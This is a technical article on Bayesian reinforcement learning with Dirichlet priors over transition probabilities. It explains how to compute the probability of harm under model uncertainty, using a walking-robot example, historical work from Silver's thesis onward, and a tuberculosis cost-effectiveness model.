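# Dirichlet Priors over Transition Probabilities and Planning under Model Uncertainty

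## Unknown transition probabilities and the Dirichlet distribution

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. It consists of states, actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) lists robotics, resource management, portfolio management and medical treatment design among the fields where such decisions arise.

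If the probabilities are known, finding a good policy (a rule for picking an action in each state) only requires computation. Usually they are unknown and have to be estimated from a limited record of past transitions. When there are finitely many states, a Dirichlet distribution is a convenient and widely used way to represent the remaining uncertainty. The planner (the person or program that picks the policy) then has to decide whether to average over that uncertainty, limit the risk it implies, or prepare for the worst case. This choice matters most when one of the possible next states is harmful.

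The running example is a walking robot that stands on a narrow ledge and takes the action "step". It can advance to the next position, stay where it is, or fall. These outcomes have unknown probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, which sum to 1 and make up the transition row for that state and action. In 20 trials the robot advanced 17 times, stayed 3 times and never fell.

Even someone who knew the row of transition probabilities exactly could not predict the next step with certainty. This randomness is aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the row itself, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call "parameter uncertainty". For example, 20 trials without a fall are consistent with a fall probability of 1 in 1,000, but they do not rule out 1 in 20, because a robot with that fall probability would still complete 20 steps without falling about 36% of the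 time. More trials would distinguish these two cases.

### The density and the update

With three outcomes, the possible rows form a triangle. Each corner is a row in which one outcome is certain, and each interior point is a row in which all three can happen. The general name for this shape, with any number k of outcomes, is a simplex. A Dirichlet distribution spreads probability over the points of the simplex, with density

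f(p₁, …, pₖ) = C · p₁^(α₁−1) · p₂^(α₂−1) ⋯ pₖ^(αₖ−1)

The positive numbers α₁, …, αₖ are the concentration parameters, and their sum α₀ is the total concentration. The constant C = Γ(α₀) / [Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(αₖ)] makes the density integrate to 1. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, with Γ(n) = (n−1)! for any positive whole number n. If every α equals 1, all the exponents are zero and the density is flat, so no row starts out more plausible than any other. The prior for the robot (the distribution before any data) is this flat Dirichlet(1,1,1). With two outcomes, the Dirichlet is the beta distribution.

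Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution after the data, as the prior times the probability of the data, rescaled to integrate to 1. Each trial is a draw from a categorical distribution, which just means that outcome i occurs with probability pᵢ. A particular sequence with n₁ outcomes of type 1, n₂ of type 2 and so on therefore has probability p₁^n₁ · p₂^n₂ ⋯ pₖ^nₖ. Multiply this by the prior density and the exponents add:

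p₁^(α₁+n₁−1) · p₂^(α₂+n₂−1) ⋯ pₖ^(αₖ+nₖ−1)

This is again a Dirichlet density, with parameters α₁+n₁, …, αₖ+nₖ. Statisticians call a prior that keeps its form in this way conjugate. Learning consists only of adding observed counts to the concentration parameters, which is why people often describe those parameters as prior counts. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect the posterior, and updating once on a batch of 20 trials gives the same result as updating after each trial.

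For the robot, adding the counts 17, 3 and 0 to the Dirichlet(1,1,1) prior gives a Dirichlet(18,4,1) posterior. Its density is 526,680 · p₁^17 · p₂^3, which does not contain the fall probability. The density peaks at the observed frequencies (0.85, 0.15, 0), on the edge of the triangle where falling is impossible. The posterior mean is less optimistic because most of the triangle's area lies away from that edge. The marginal distribution of the fall probability is Beta(1,22), the starting point for any estimate of harm.

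An MDP has many rows, and the data usually arrive as one long run rather than as separate trials of a single action, but the same algebra works. The probability of a run is the product of one transition probability for each step, multiplied by factors for the starting state and the policy's choice of actions. If the starting state carries no information about the rows, and the policy depends only on what has already happened, those extra factors do not involve the unknown probabilities and they cancel. The remaining factors can be grouped by state and action, with one group per row. A planner can therefore change its policy partway through the run in response to the data and still update by counting.

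### Means, variances and the total concentration

Write mᵢ = αᵢ/α₀, using the posterior parameters. The mean, variance and covariance of the unknown probabilities are

mean of pᵢ = mᵢ

variance of pᵢ = mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (α₀ + 1)

covariance of pᵢ and pⱼ = −mᵢmⱼ / (α₀ + 1)

For the robot, α₀ is 23. The posterior mean is 18/23 (0.783) for advancing, 4/23 (0.174) for staying, and 1/23 (0.043) for falling, with standard deviations of 0.084, 0.077, and 0.042 respectively. The fall probability is the smallest of the three and the least well known relative to its size, because its standard deviation is about as large as its mean.

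The mean m₃ is also the probability that the next step ends in a fall, averaged over all the transition rows that remain possible. Whether that step ends in a fall is a yes-or-no quantity with variance m₃(1 − m₃), about 0.0416. Of this, 0.0017 is epistemic (the variance of p₃ itself) and 0.0399 is aleatoric. The epistemic share for a single step is always 1/(α₀ + 1), which is 1/24 here. A one-step forecast therefore reveals almost nothing about how uncertain the fall probability is.

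The total concentration controls how far the true row might lie from the mean. Dirichlet(1,1,1) and Dirichlet(100,100,100) both give each outcome a mean probability of one third, so they lead to the same forecast for the next step. Under Dirichlet(1,1,1), however, the true row is more likely to be far from the mean, so the robot's 20 trials have more influence on later forecasts.

| Prior | Mean of each outcome | Standard deviation | Means after 17, 3 and 0 observations |
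| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirichlet(1,1,1) | 0.33 | 0.236 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.04 |
| Dirichlet(100,100,100) | 0.33 | 0.027 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.31 |

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean, weighted by the prior's total concentration, and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of trials. Twenty observations therefore count for much more than a prior with a total concentration of 3, but much less than one with a total of 300. After 20 steps without a fall, a planner who started from Dirichlet(100,100,100) would still put the chance of falling at 31%. That estimate is reasonable if the prior represents about 300 earlier trials on the same ledge, but unreasonable if someone chose the numbers because they looked neutral.

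Using a single total for the whole row is also a restriction. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, an MIT doctoral thesis, wanted to let an analyst state a prior mean and a prior variance for every outcome. For k outcomes that requires 2k − 1 free numbers, but a Dirichlet has only k. Silver looked for a richer distribution that would still update easily but did not find one, so he matched the means exactly and chose the total by least squares. In his numerical example the means are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the desired variances are 0.004, 0.008, 0.001 and 0.004. The fitted parameters are 5, 9, 14 and 19, which give variances of roughly 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005. The third outcome, which the analyst was surest about, gets more than four times the desired variance, and the second, which the analyst was least sure about, gets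 less than half.

The Dirichlet also makes the covariance between every pair of probabilities negative. Some negative correlation is unavoidable in numbers that sum to 1, but it need not hold for every pair. An engineer might suspect that staying and falling both come from poor grip, so that a ledge where one is more likely would also make the other more likely, but no choice of concentration parameters can express this positive correlation.

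### What the counts take for granted

Updating by counting assumes, among other things, that the states are finite in number, known in advance and visible to the planner. A Dirichlet has one component for each next state listed in the model, so an unlisted outcome, such as the robot damaging its foot, has probability zero.

Another assumption is the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. If the ledge is slippery after rain and the state description omits the weather, the 20 trials mix two rows of transition probabilities, and the posterior describes a blend that may match neither.

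The probabilities must also stay fixed. Silver assumed that each transition probability is drawn once and held constant while the process runs. In a related model, he compared the unknown transition matrix to one chosen by an opponent who is not allowed to change it afterwards. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (Ross and Pineau, 2008) likewise assumes that the transition function does not change over time. Under this assumption, an observation from last year counts as much as one from this morning, which is wrong for a robot whose motors wear out.

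The remaining assumption, independence between rows, shapes the method most. Silver gave each state its own Dirichlet and treated the rows separately. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe this independence as a common assumption in the later literature, which extends the scheme to a row for each state and action. If the rows are independent in the prior, they stay independent in the posterior, because the probability of the data splits into one factor per row. Each observed transition therefore updates only its own row. An MDP with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 rows and 40,000 concentration parameters, and each transition adds 1 to just one of those parameters.

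The drawback is that nothing learned in one state carries over to another. Suppose the next position on the ledge looks identical. After 20 trials at the first position, the planner's average fall probability there is 1/23. The second position has had no trials, so its row is still Dirichlet(1,1,1) and its average fall probability is 1/3, nearly eight times as high. A person watching would expect the two positions to be similar. The planner could pool the counts into one shared row, but that would assume the positions are exactly alike, when they are probably somewhere between identical and unrelated.

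Silver's thesis also contains a model in which observations of one row of the transition matrix change the forecasts for other rows. The analyst lists a few complete transition matrices and gives each a probability of being the true one. In his example, one of two identical-looking mice is moving between two cages. Mouse 1 stays in cage 1 with probability 0.1 and leaves cage 2 with probability 0.7; for mouse 2 these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. The prior probability of mouse 1 is 0.8, so before any data, the chance that a mouse in cage 2 leaves it is 0.64. If the mouse is then seen to stay in cage 1 once, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of mouse 1 to 0.44 and the forecast for cage 2 to 0.53, although nobody has seen a mouse in cage 2. Independent Dirichlet rows cannot produce this effect. However, the analyst has to write down the candidate matrices, and the true one may not be among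 them.

In 2008, Ross and Pineau estimated that most existing Bayesian methods of this type could handle only 10 to 20 states, partly because learning a large table of unrelated rows takes so much data, and partly because planning over all possible posteriors becomes intractable. To handle larger problems, they describe a state by several features and let each feature depend on only a few others. One of their test problems is a computer network in which a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbours have failed. Ten machines, each running or failed, make 1,024 states, so a plain table needs over a million concentration parameters per action. If the machines form a ring and each depends only on itself and its two neighbours, 160 per action are enough. The Dirichlets are still independent, but each now belongs to a local condition such as "running, with one neighbour down", which recurs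 across many states. Every transition updates one count for each machine. Their method also learns which features depend on which, and they reported good performance on problems with thousands of states. The gain depends on the problem having this kind of structure.

### From Silver's thesis to Bayesian reinforcement learning

Earlier statistical work on Markov processes, which Silver dated from a 1951 paper by M. Bartlett, sought single best estimates of the transition probabilities. Silver replaced these estimates with distributions. His supervisor, Ronald Howard, had presented policy iteration, a standard procedure for solving an MDP with known probabilities, in a 1960 book. Silver called the Dirichlet the "multidimensional Beta" and credited Roy Murphy and J. E. Mosimann with developing it, at about the same time, as a prior for multinomial probabilities, though not for Markov processes.

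The thesis centres on whether to pay for observations of a process before deciding whether to use that process. Despite its title, it does not solve the general planning problem. Silver thought that incorporating uncertain transition matrices into Howard's policy iteration would be a major step forward, but that the analysis looked formidable. Even the long-run behaviour of a process was hard to describe when the rows of its transition matrix were random, so he derived exact results only for two states and used simulation for three and four.

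Martin's book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967) was based on another MIT thesis, from 1965. By 1973 there was also a game-theoretic alternative to the Bayesian treatment, in which the planner prepares for the least favourable probabilities. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* presented both formulations and used the game-theoretic solutions to bound the Bayesian value from above and below.

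A separate line of work began in control theory with A. Feldbaum's 1961 research on "dual control", where an action both steers a system and reveals something about it. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, formulated this idea as the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the form computer scientists now use. Its state combines the physical state with all the Dirichlet counts, so a plan can take into account what each action would reveal. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues organise much of their survey of model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning (methods that learn the transition probabilities explicitly and plan with the posterior) around this model. Kohar (2023), in *Bayes-Adaptive Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to systems where the time between transitions is also random.

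## Computing the probability of harm from a Dirichlet posterior

To compute the probability of harm from a Dirichlet posterior, the planner first marks some of the next states as unsafe. On the robot's ledge, only a fall counts as unsafe. In a larger model, several next states may be unsafe, and the probability of harm in one step is the sum of their probabilities. This sum has a simple exact distribution. Over several steps the calculation is harder, mainly because a run can pass through the same uncertain row more than once.

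### The risk of a single step

The distribution of a sum of Dirichlet components follows from a way of building Dirichlet vectors out of gamma variables. A gamma variable with shape α is a positive random number whose density is proportional to x^(α−1) · e^(−x). Take independent gamma variables X₁, …, Xₖ with shapes α₁, …, αₖ, write S for their total, and set pᵢ = Xᵢ/S. The joint density of the X's is proportional to

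x₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ xₖ^(αₖ−1) · e^(−(x₁ + ⋯ + xₖ))

Now describe the same numbers by their total and their proportions. Substituting xᵢ = S·pᵢ, and including the factor S^(k−1) that the change of variables brings in, turns the density into

[p₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ pₖ^(αₖ−1)] · [S^(α₀−1) · e^(−S)]

The bracket with the p's is the Dirichlet density, so the proportions have a Dirichlet(α₁, …, αₖ) distribution. The bracket with S is a gamma density with shape α₀, so the sum of independent gamma variables is also gamma, with shape equal to the sum of their shapes.

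Suppose the planner pools several outcomes into one. Their gamma variables add up to a single gamma variable with the pooled shape, and dividing by S gives a Dirichlet vector again, in which the pooled outcome's parameter is the sum of the old ones. Statisticians call this the aggregation property. If U is the set of unsafe next states and α_U is the sum of their parameters, pooling everything into "unsafe" and "safe" leaves only two outcomes, and so the total unsafe probability p_U has the distribution

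Beta(α_U, α₀ − α_U), with mean α_U/α₀

The robot's fall probability has a Beta(1,22) posterior with mean 1/23 (0.043). Its density is 22(1 − x)^21, so the chance that the fall probability exceeds x is (1 − x)^22. For x = 0.1, this is 0.9^22, or 0.098. Solving (1 − x)^22 = 0.05 gives a 95% credible upper bound of 0.127. The mean is higher than the median of 0.031 because there is a small posterior probability that the ledge is much worse than the trials suggest.

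If the ledge were crumbling, staying put might be unsafe too. The combined probability of staying or falling follows Beta(5,18), with mean 0.217. Beta tails usually have no formula as short as (1 − x)^22, but when both parameters are whole numbers, the chance that a Beta(a,b) variable exceeds x equals the chance of at most a − 1 successes in a + b − 1 independent trials with success probability x. The chance that the combined probability exceeds 0.3 is therefore the chance of at most 4 successes in 22 trials with success probability 0.3, which is 0.165. When the parameters are not whole numbers, standard statistical software can compute the tail.

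### Risk over several steps

The m-step risk is the probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps under a given policy. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig et al., 2023) computes it by working backwards from the end of the horizon. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one. With n + 1 steps left, the risk in an unsafe state is still 1. The risk in a safe state is the sum, over all next states, of the probability of moving to that state times the risk there with n steps left.

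Unrolling this recursion gives a sum of products. Each product belongs to one path from the starting state to an unsafe state, and multiplies the transition probabilities along that path. The m-step risk is therefore a polynomial in the unknown probabilities. Suppose that advancing takes the robot off the ledge to safe ground, and that after staying it tries again. Its two-step risk is

p₃ + p₂p₃

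and its three-step risk is p₃ + p₂p₃ + p₂²p₃.

The polynomial depends on the policy. Mitta and colleagues assume that after the action under assessment, the agent always takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, and they fix these later actions before calculating the uncertainty in the risk. Their result therefore applies to an agent that takes the assessed action once and then acts as cautiously as it can. An agent that kept experimenting could face a higher risk.

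The easiest estimate, the plug-in risk, replaces every unknown probability with its posterior mean and runs the recursion once. For two steps on the ledge it is 1/23 + (4/23)(1/23), or 0.0510. A planner who is uncertain about the rows wants the expected risk, which is the average of the polynomial over the whole posterior. The two risks are not always equal.

### When the plug-in risk is right, and when it isn't

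The posterior mean of the probability of harm equals the plug-in risk if the policy is fixed, the rows are independent in the posterior, and no path uses the same row twice. Each product in the polynomial then contains at most one probability from any row, so independence makes the mean of the product equal to the product of the means. Adding up these means gives the plug-in risk. The third condition always holds for a single step and for any model in which a run can never return to an earlier state, such as a decision tree.

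Suppose the robot has made 20 trials on each of ten separate ledges, with the same results on each as before. It now takes one step on each ledge, and an operator carries it to the next whether or not it advanced. Each step uses a different row, and the expected probability of at least one fall is 1 − (22/23)^10, or 0.359, the same as the plug-in risk.

If the robot instead takes all ten steps on one ledge, and the operator returns it to the starting position after each step, the risk is 1 − (1 − p₃)^10. The plug-in figure is still 0.359. The probability of a safe step, 1 − p₃, follows Beta(22,1), and the average of its tenth power is 22/32, so the expected risk is 10/32, or 0.313. A planner with a risk limit of one third would therefore reject the ten steps if it used the plug-in figure but allow them if it used the expected risk.

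The gap arises because each safe step is evidence that the ledge is a good one. After t further steps without a fall, the average probability that the next step is safe is (22 + t)/(23 + t). Multiplying these for t = 0 to 9 gives

(22/23) · (23/24) · (24/25) ⋯ (31/32) = 22/32

whereas the posterior mean model holds the figure at 22/23 throughout. Over long horizons the discrepancy becomes large. The expected chance of 100 steps without a fall is 22/122, or 0.180, but the plug-in chance is 0.012, which is 15 times too low.

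The plug-in estimate, which is too high over ten steps when one fall causes harm, is too low with the same posterior when harm requires two falls. This would be the case if the robot wore a tether that held for one fall but broke at the second. Over two steps, the probability of harm would be p₃², which has an expectation of 0.0036 and a plug-in value of (1/23)², or 0.0019. The expectation is higher because a first fall would be evidence of a bad ledge and would raise the average probability of a second from 1/23 to 2/24. Over ten steps, the expected probability of two or more falls is 0.091 and the plug-in value is 0.067.

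Jensen's inequality explains the direction of the error. If a function of p₃ is concave (it bends downwards), its average lies below its value at the average of p₃, and if it is convex, its average lies above. The chance of at least one fall in ten steps is concave in p₃, while p₃² is convex. The chance of two or more falls in ten steps is convex for p₃ below 1/9 and concave above, so the planner has to calculate the error to find its direction.

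Reusing a row doesn't always make the plug-in value wrong. If the robot keeps trying until it either advances or falls, the probability that it falls is p₃/(p₁ + p₃). By the gamma construction, this equals X₃/(X₁ + X₃), which follows Beta(1,18) and has mean 1/19. The plug-in value is (1/23)/(19/23), also 1/19. If the robot stops after at most two tries, however, the expected risk is 0.0507, slightly below the plug-in value of 0.0510.

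### Exact moments of a Dirichlet row

All the expectations above come from one formula. Suppose a path uses outcome 1 of a row r₁ times, outcome 2 r₂ times, and so on, for a total of r uses. Multiplying the Dirichlet density by p₁^r₁ ⋯ pₖ^rₖ raises the exponents, which gives an unnormalised Dirichlet density with parameters αᵢ + rᵢ. Its integral is the ratio of the two normalising constants. Writing that ratio with rising products instead of gamma functions gives

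E[p₁^r₁ ⋯ pₖ^rₖ] = [∏ᵢ αᵢ(αᵢ + 1) ⋯ (αᵢ + rᵢ − 1)] / [α₀(α₀ + 1) ⋯ (α₀ + r − 1)]

An outcome with rᵢ = 0 contributes a factor of 1. For example, the average of p₂p₃ is (4 · 1)/(23 · 24), or 0.0072, and the average of p₃² is (1 · 2)/(23 · 24), or 0.0036. In the formula, as in learning by counting, each use of an outcome adds 1 to its parameter and 1 to the total. With several independent rows, the planner applies the formula to each row and multiplies the results.

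The planner can find the expected m-step risk exactly by expanding the polynomial, applying the formula to each term and adding the results. Doing the same with the square of the polynomial gives the second moment, and hence the variance. For ten steps on one ledge, the average of (1 − p₃)^10 is 22/32 and the average of (1 − p₃)^20 is 22/42, so the variance of the risk is 22/42 − (22/32)², or 0.0512, and the standard deviation is 0.226.

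In this example, the ten-step risk rises with the fall probability p₃, so the 95% upper bound of 0.127 on p₃ gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − (1 − 0.127)^10, or 0.744, on the ten-step risk. That is far above the expected risk of 0.313, so the planner cannot treat the expected risk as a cautious estimate.

Exact expansion is difficult because it can produce so many terms. In a model with ten states that can all reach one another, there are up to ten billion paths of ten steps from a given starting state. Grouping paths that use the same transitions equally often reduces the number of terms, but that number still grows quickly with the horizon and the number of rows. The recursion for the plug-in risk avoids this problem because it makes only one pass through the transition probabilities for each step of the horizon.

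### The first-order Taylor approximation

Mitta and colleagues keep the cheap recursion and add an estimate of the spread. They replace the polynomial R(p) by its linear approximation around the vector m of posterior means. With dᵢ for the derivative of R with respect to pᵢ, evaluated at m, this is

R(p) ≈ R(m) + Σᵢ dᵢ(pᵢ − mᵢ)

Each difference pᵢ − mᵢ averages to zero, so the approximate mean is R(m), the plug-in risk. Squaring the linear part and averaging gives the approximate variance:

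Var R ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢdⱼ · Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ)

Probabilities from different rows have zero covariance, so the double sum splits into one piece per row. Putting in the Dirichlet covariances reduces each piece to

[Σᵢ mᵢdᵢ² − (Σᵢ mᵢdᵢ)²] / (α₀ + 1)

where the sums run over the next states of that row. A row adds a lot to the variance if its next states lead to very different risks, if the policy is likely to use it often, and if the planner has few observations of it. A planner can therefore use the separate pieces to see which action most needs further trials.

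For ten steps on one ledge, the derivative of the risk with respect to the fall probability is 10 · (22/23)^9, or 6.70. Multiplying this by the fall probability's standard deviation of 0.0416 gives an approximate standard deviation for the risk of 0.279, about 23% more than the exact 0.226. For two falls in two steps, the approximation gives 0.0036, about half the exact 0.0073. Like the plug-in mean, the approximation can be too high or too low.

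Mitta and colleagues also prove a limit theorem. If the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, and the true risk is neither 0 nor 1, then the difference between the plug-in risk and the true risk, divided by the approximate standard deviation, tends towards a standard normal distribution. This justifies the method when data are plentiful, but it does not bound the error after, say, 20 trials. However many trials there are, the normal limit becomes useful only once the robot has fallen a fair number of times. After 2,000 steps without a fall, the plug-in risk over ten steps is very close to the expected risk (0.00498 against 0.00497), but the plug-in value for two falls in two steps is still only half the expected value. This is because the standard deviation of p₃ remains about as large as its mean, and p₃² is far from linear over that range.

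Mitta and colleagues' experiments used horizons of two steps in a bridge-crossing task and two or three in a version of Pac-Man. A path this short can reuse a row only once or twice, so the experiments provide little evidence about longer horizons. The agent also used the approximate mean and variance for a different purpose, to decide which actions it could try while learning. It did this by putting them into Cantelli's inequality, a general bound on how far a quantity is likely to exceed its mean.

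Keeping the second-order term of the Taylor series improves the estimate of the mean. This term is half the second derivative times the variance of the fall probability. It changes the ten-step estimate from 0.359 to 0.304, much closer to the exact value of 0.313. For two falls in two steps, it gives the exact answer because the Taylor series of p₃² has no terms beyond the second order.

### Bias and variance in estimated values

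A second-order analysis of this kind predates the work on risk. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, studied the value of a policy, meaning its expected total reward when a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. The run never ends, so it can reuse rows without limit. If P is the transition matrix under the policy and R the vector of expected rewards, the vector of values is

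(I − γP)^(−1) R = R + γPR + γ²P²R + ⋯

and errors in P enter through every power of the matrix.

Their main analysis is frequentist. It treats the true probabilities as fixed, estimates them by observed frequencies, and derives how the resulting value estimates would vary from one dataset to another. Let N be the number of observations of the least-sampled state-action pair that the policy uses. If the sample sizes of the other pairs grow in proportion to N, the bias in the estimated value shrinks like 1/N and the standard deviation like 1/√N. With plenty of data, the standard deviation is therefore much larger than the bias.

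Mannor and colleagues checked this on records from the women's apparel division of a mail-order catalogue firm, with about 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. Every few weeks the firm decided whether to mail each customer a catalogue. The model sorted customers into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent. They split the data into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations, estimated the value of the firm's existing policy from each, and treated the estimate from the full data, $28.54 per customer, as the true value.

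The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, which was not significantly different from $28.54, but their standard deviation was $0.97. So even a firm with more than half a million observations could easily have misjudged the value by a dollar. These results used a discount factor of 0.98. In a related experiment with larger subsamples, raising the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.996 increased the average bias from 0.42% to 2.38% of the true value, because later steps then count for more and the errors in P build up. The formulas were also less accurate at the higher discount factor. The true value lay within two estimated standard deviations about 95% of the time at 0.98, as expected, but only 92% of the time at 0.996.

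The plug-in bias may still matter for safety. The transitions that could occur in the catalogue data had about 1,400 observations each in a typical subsample. The analysis also treats any transition that never appears in the data as impossible. For the robot, this would give a fall probability of zero with an estimated standard deviation of zero, and so a ten-step risk of zero with no apparent uncertainty. The *Electronic Companion* to Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) gives a Bayesian version that avoids this problem. It replaces observed frequencies with Dirichlet posterior means and uses the Dirichlet covariances. If all the prior parameters are zero, it reduces to the original formulas apart from the "+1" in α₀ + 1.

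A larger bias appears when the planner uses the same data to choose a policy and to evaluate it. Mannor and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that both have an average reward of zero. Whichever action looks better in the sample will usually have a positive estimated reward, because the planner picked the larger of two noisy estimates. In the catalogue data, the estimated values of policies optimised on 1% of the observations were too high by about 6.3% of the true optimal value of $33.59. The same effect would make a policy look too safe if the planner chose it for having the lowest estimated risk. Mannor and colleagues correct the estimate by using a separate sample to evaluate the chosen policy, but the policy itself is still somewhat worse than the true optimum.

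Under Bayesian averaging, this selection effect needs no further correction, because once the planner has conditioned on the data, the expected risk of a policy doesn't depend on how the planner chose it. That argument is only as reliable as the prior and the model, and using a fresh validation sample requires less trust in either.

### Sampling whole models

Monte Carlo simulation avoids both the long expansion and the linear approximation. The planner proceeds as follows:

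1. For every row that the policy might use, draw one gamma variable per next state, with that state's posterior parameter as the shape, and divide each by their total. The result is a random draw from the row's Dirichlet posterior.
2. Run the recursion in the MDP made of these rows, with the policy held fixed, and record the m-step risk.
3. Repeat this many times.

The mean and standard deviation of the recorded risks estimate the posterior mean and standard deviation of the true risk. The share of recorded risks above a limit estimates the probability that the true risk exceeds that limit, and their 95th percentile estimates the 95% credible bound. The method works for any horizon and any pattern of reuse.

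The planner must keep the sampled rows fixed for the whole run, since drawing a new row at every step on the single ledge would give the plug-in figure of 0.359 again. It should also compute the risk within each sampled model instead of simulating one run per model and recording whether the robot fell. Over many models, the fraction of simulated runs with a fall would converge to the expected risk of 0.313, but the planner could not tell from these yes-or-no results that the risk has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.744.

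The accuracy depends on the number of draws. If the true tail probability is q, the estimate from N independent draws has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q)/N)

With 10,000 draws and q = 0.098, the standard error of the estimate of q is about 0.003. The standard error of the estimated ten-step mean is 0.226/√10,000, or about 0.002. The number of unknown rows does not appear in either formula, although a larger model takes longer to solve for each draw.

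Rare tails need many more draws, because the error must be small relative to the tail probability q, and only a fraction q of the draws land in the tail. Bringing the standard error down to a tenth of q takes about 100/q draws when q is small. Roughly 900 draws are enough to estimate the chance that the fall probability exceeds 0.1. The chance that it exceeds 0.3 is 0.7^22, or about 0.0004, and estimating it equally well takes about 256,000 draws. In a sample of 10,000, only about four would lie beyond 0.3. A tail probability of one in a million would take 100 million draws. For a single step, the beta formula gives these probabilities directly, so simulation is unnecessary. For longer horizons, the planner can use importance sampling, which draws more heavily from the dangerous part of the posterior and gives those draws less weight.

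### An example from health economics

Health economists use the same procedure to compare treatments and call it probabilistic sensitivity analysis. Their models often follow a group of patients through states such as "on treatment", "cured" and "dead", with a fixed set of transition probabilities for each treatment. Analysts traditionally tested these models by varying one input at a time. Briggs, Goeree and colleagues (2002), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Cost-Effectiveness Models*, objected that this is likely to understate the uncertainty, because the inputs do not vary in isolation. They recommended giving every input a distribution and sampling all of them together. They also stressed that these distributions should describe uncertainty about averages over a population of patients, which is epistemic, rather than variation from patient to patient, which is aleatoric.

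Transition probabilities drawn separately will generally not sum to 1. Modellers often avoided this problem by allowing only two branches at each chance event. Briggs, Ades and Price (2003), in *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Trees with Multiple Branches*, proposed the Dirichlet distribution instead and used it to generate a full random transition matrix. They also pointed out that a Bayesian approach can handle transitions that nobody has observed. The robot's 20 recorded trials include no falls, so resampling them would never produce one, but every draw from Dirichlet(18,4,1) contains a positive fall probability.

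*Cost-effectiveness of BPaL-based and 9-month modified all-oral short treatment regimens* (Yatskevich, 2026) compares two shorter treatments for drug-resistant tuberculosis in Belarus with the standard one, which takes at least 18 months. The model has eight health states and moves in monthly steps for 20 years, so the same row of transition probabilities applies each month that a patient remains in a state. Each of the analysis's 1,000 draws sampled transition probabilities from Dirichlet distributions, quality of life from beta distributions and costs from gamma distributions.

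The main result was net benefit, which values each additional year of life in full health at $6,102 and subtracts the additional cost. Compared with the standard treatment, the 24-week treatment had a net benefit of $24,274 per patient in the base case, which sets every input to its central estimate. The mean over the 1,000 draws was $27,586, and the middle half of the draws ranged from $16,248 to $37,645. If the draws are roughly normal, that range implies a Monte Carlo error of about $500 in the mean, so the $3,312 difference between the mean and the base case is too large to be sampling noise.

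Almost all of the gap comes from costs. The average saving rose from $12,603 in the base case to $16,127 over the draws, while the health gain barely changed, from 1.91 to 1.88 years. The gap does not measure the effect of the Dirichlet rows alone, because costs and quality of life also varied. However, total cost is a weighted sum of the unit costs, so independent cost draws centred on the base-case values would not change its mean. The repeated use of uncertain transition probabilities and input distributions whose means differ from the base-case values could both contribute to the rise. The ranking of the treatments stayed the same, but the base case alone would have shown a smaller average benefit and no sign of how widely it might vary.

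### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on whether the planner needs the mean, spread or tail of the posterior probability of harm, and on whether a run can return to the same row. The examples in the table refer to the robot after 20 trials without a fall.

| Risk term | Suitable method | Example | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of harm on the next step, with its bounds | Beta marginal | Mean 0.043, 95% bound 0.127 | Covers one step only |
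| Expected m-step risk, no row used twice on any path | Plug-in risk | 0.359 for one step on each of ten ledges | Needs a fixed policy and independent rows |
| Expected m-step risk with reused rows, short horizon or few rows | Exact Dirichlet moments | 0.313 for ten steps on one ledge | Number of terms grows quickly |
| Spread of m-step risk, when harm already appears many times in the data | First-order Taylor approximation | 0.279 against an exact 0.226, with no falls in the data | Can be too high or too low when harm is rare |
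| Mean, spread and bounds of m-step risk in a general model | Monte Carlo sampling | Standard error 0.003 for a tail of 0.098 with 10,000 draws | Rare tails need very many draws |

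## Planning for the best average outcome under the posterior

A safer policy may achieve less, so the planner needs more than an estimate of risk to choose a policy. The standard Bayesian rule is to give every outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and to pick the policy with the highest expected utility. The expectation averages over both the randomness of the outcomes and the uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

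### The argument for averaging

Suppose the robot can use either of two ledges. Engineers have tested the first so many times that they know its fall probability is 1/23. The second is the ledge with 20 trials, where the fall probability has a Beta(1,22) posterior with the same mean. For a single step, the chance of a fall is therefore 1/23 on both. A planner that gave up some reward to avoid the second ledge, just because its risk is less certain, would not reduce the chance of a fall on that step.

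If the robot takes ten steps and the operator returns it to the start after each one, the chance of at least one fall is 0.359 on the first ledge and 0.313 on the second. A penalty for model uncertainty could therefore send the robot to the first ledge, even though a fall is more likely there under the posterior.

The posterior gives a probability for each model, and each model gives a probability for each outcome of a policy. Multiplying these and summing over the models gives the overall probability of each outcome. If the planner accepts the posterior and the utilities, its choice depends only on the utilities and these overall probabilities. Risk aversion belongs in the utilities. If losing two robots is more than twice as bad as losing one, the planner can give losing two a utility more than twice as negative, and a separate caution term would count the same aversion again.

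Ghavamzadeh and colleagues list handling parameter uncertainty among the main advantages of Bayesian methods. They considered the non-Bayesian alternatives of the time either very conservative or computationally infeasible.

### Making the counts part of the state

The simplest way to plan is to solve the posterior mean model, which is also used to compute the plug-in risk. This can misestimate the risk. It also ignores what the planner will learn while acting, because it keeps the counts fixed for the whole plan.

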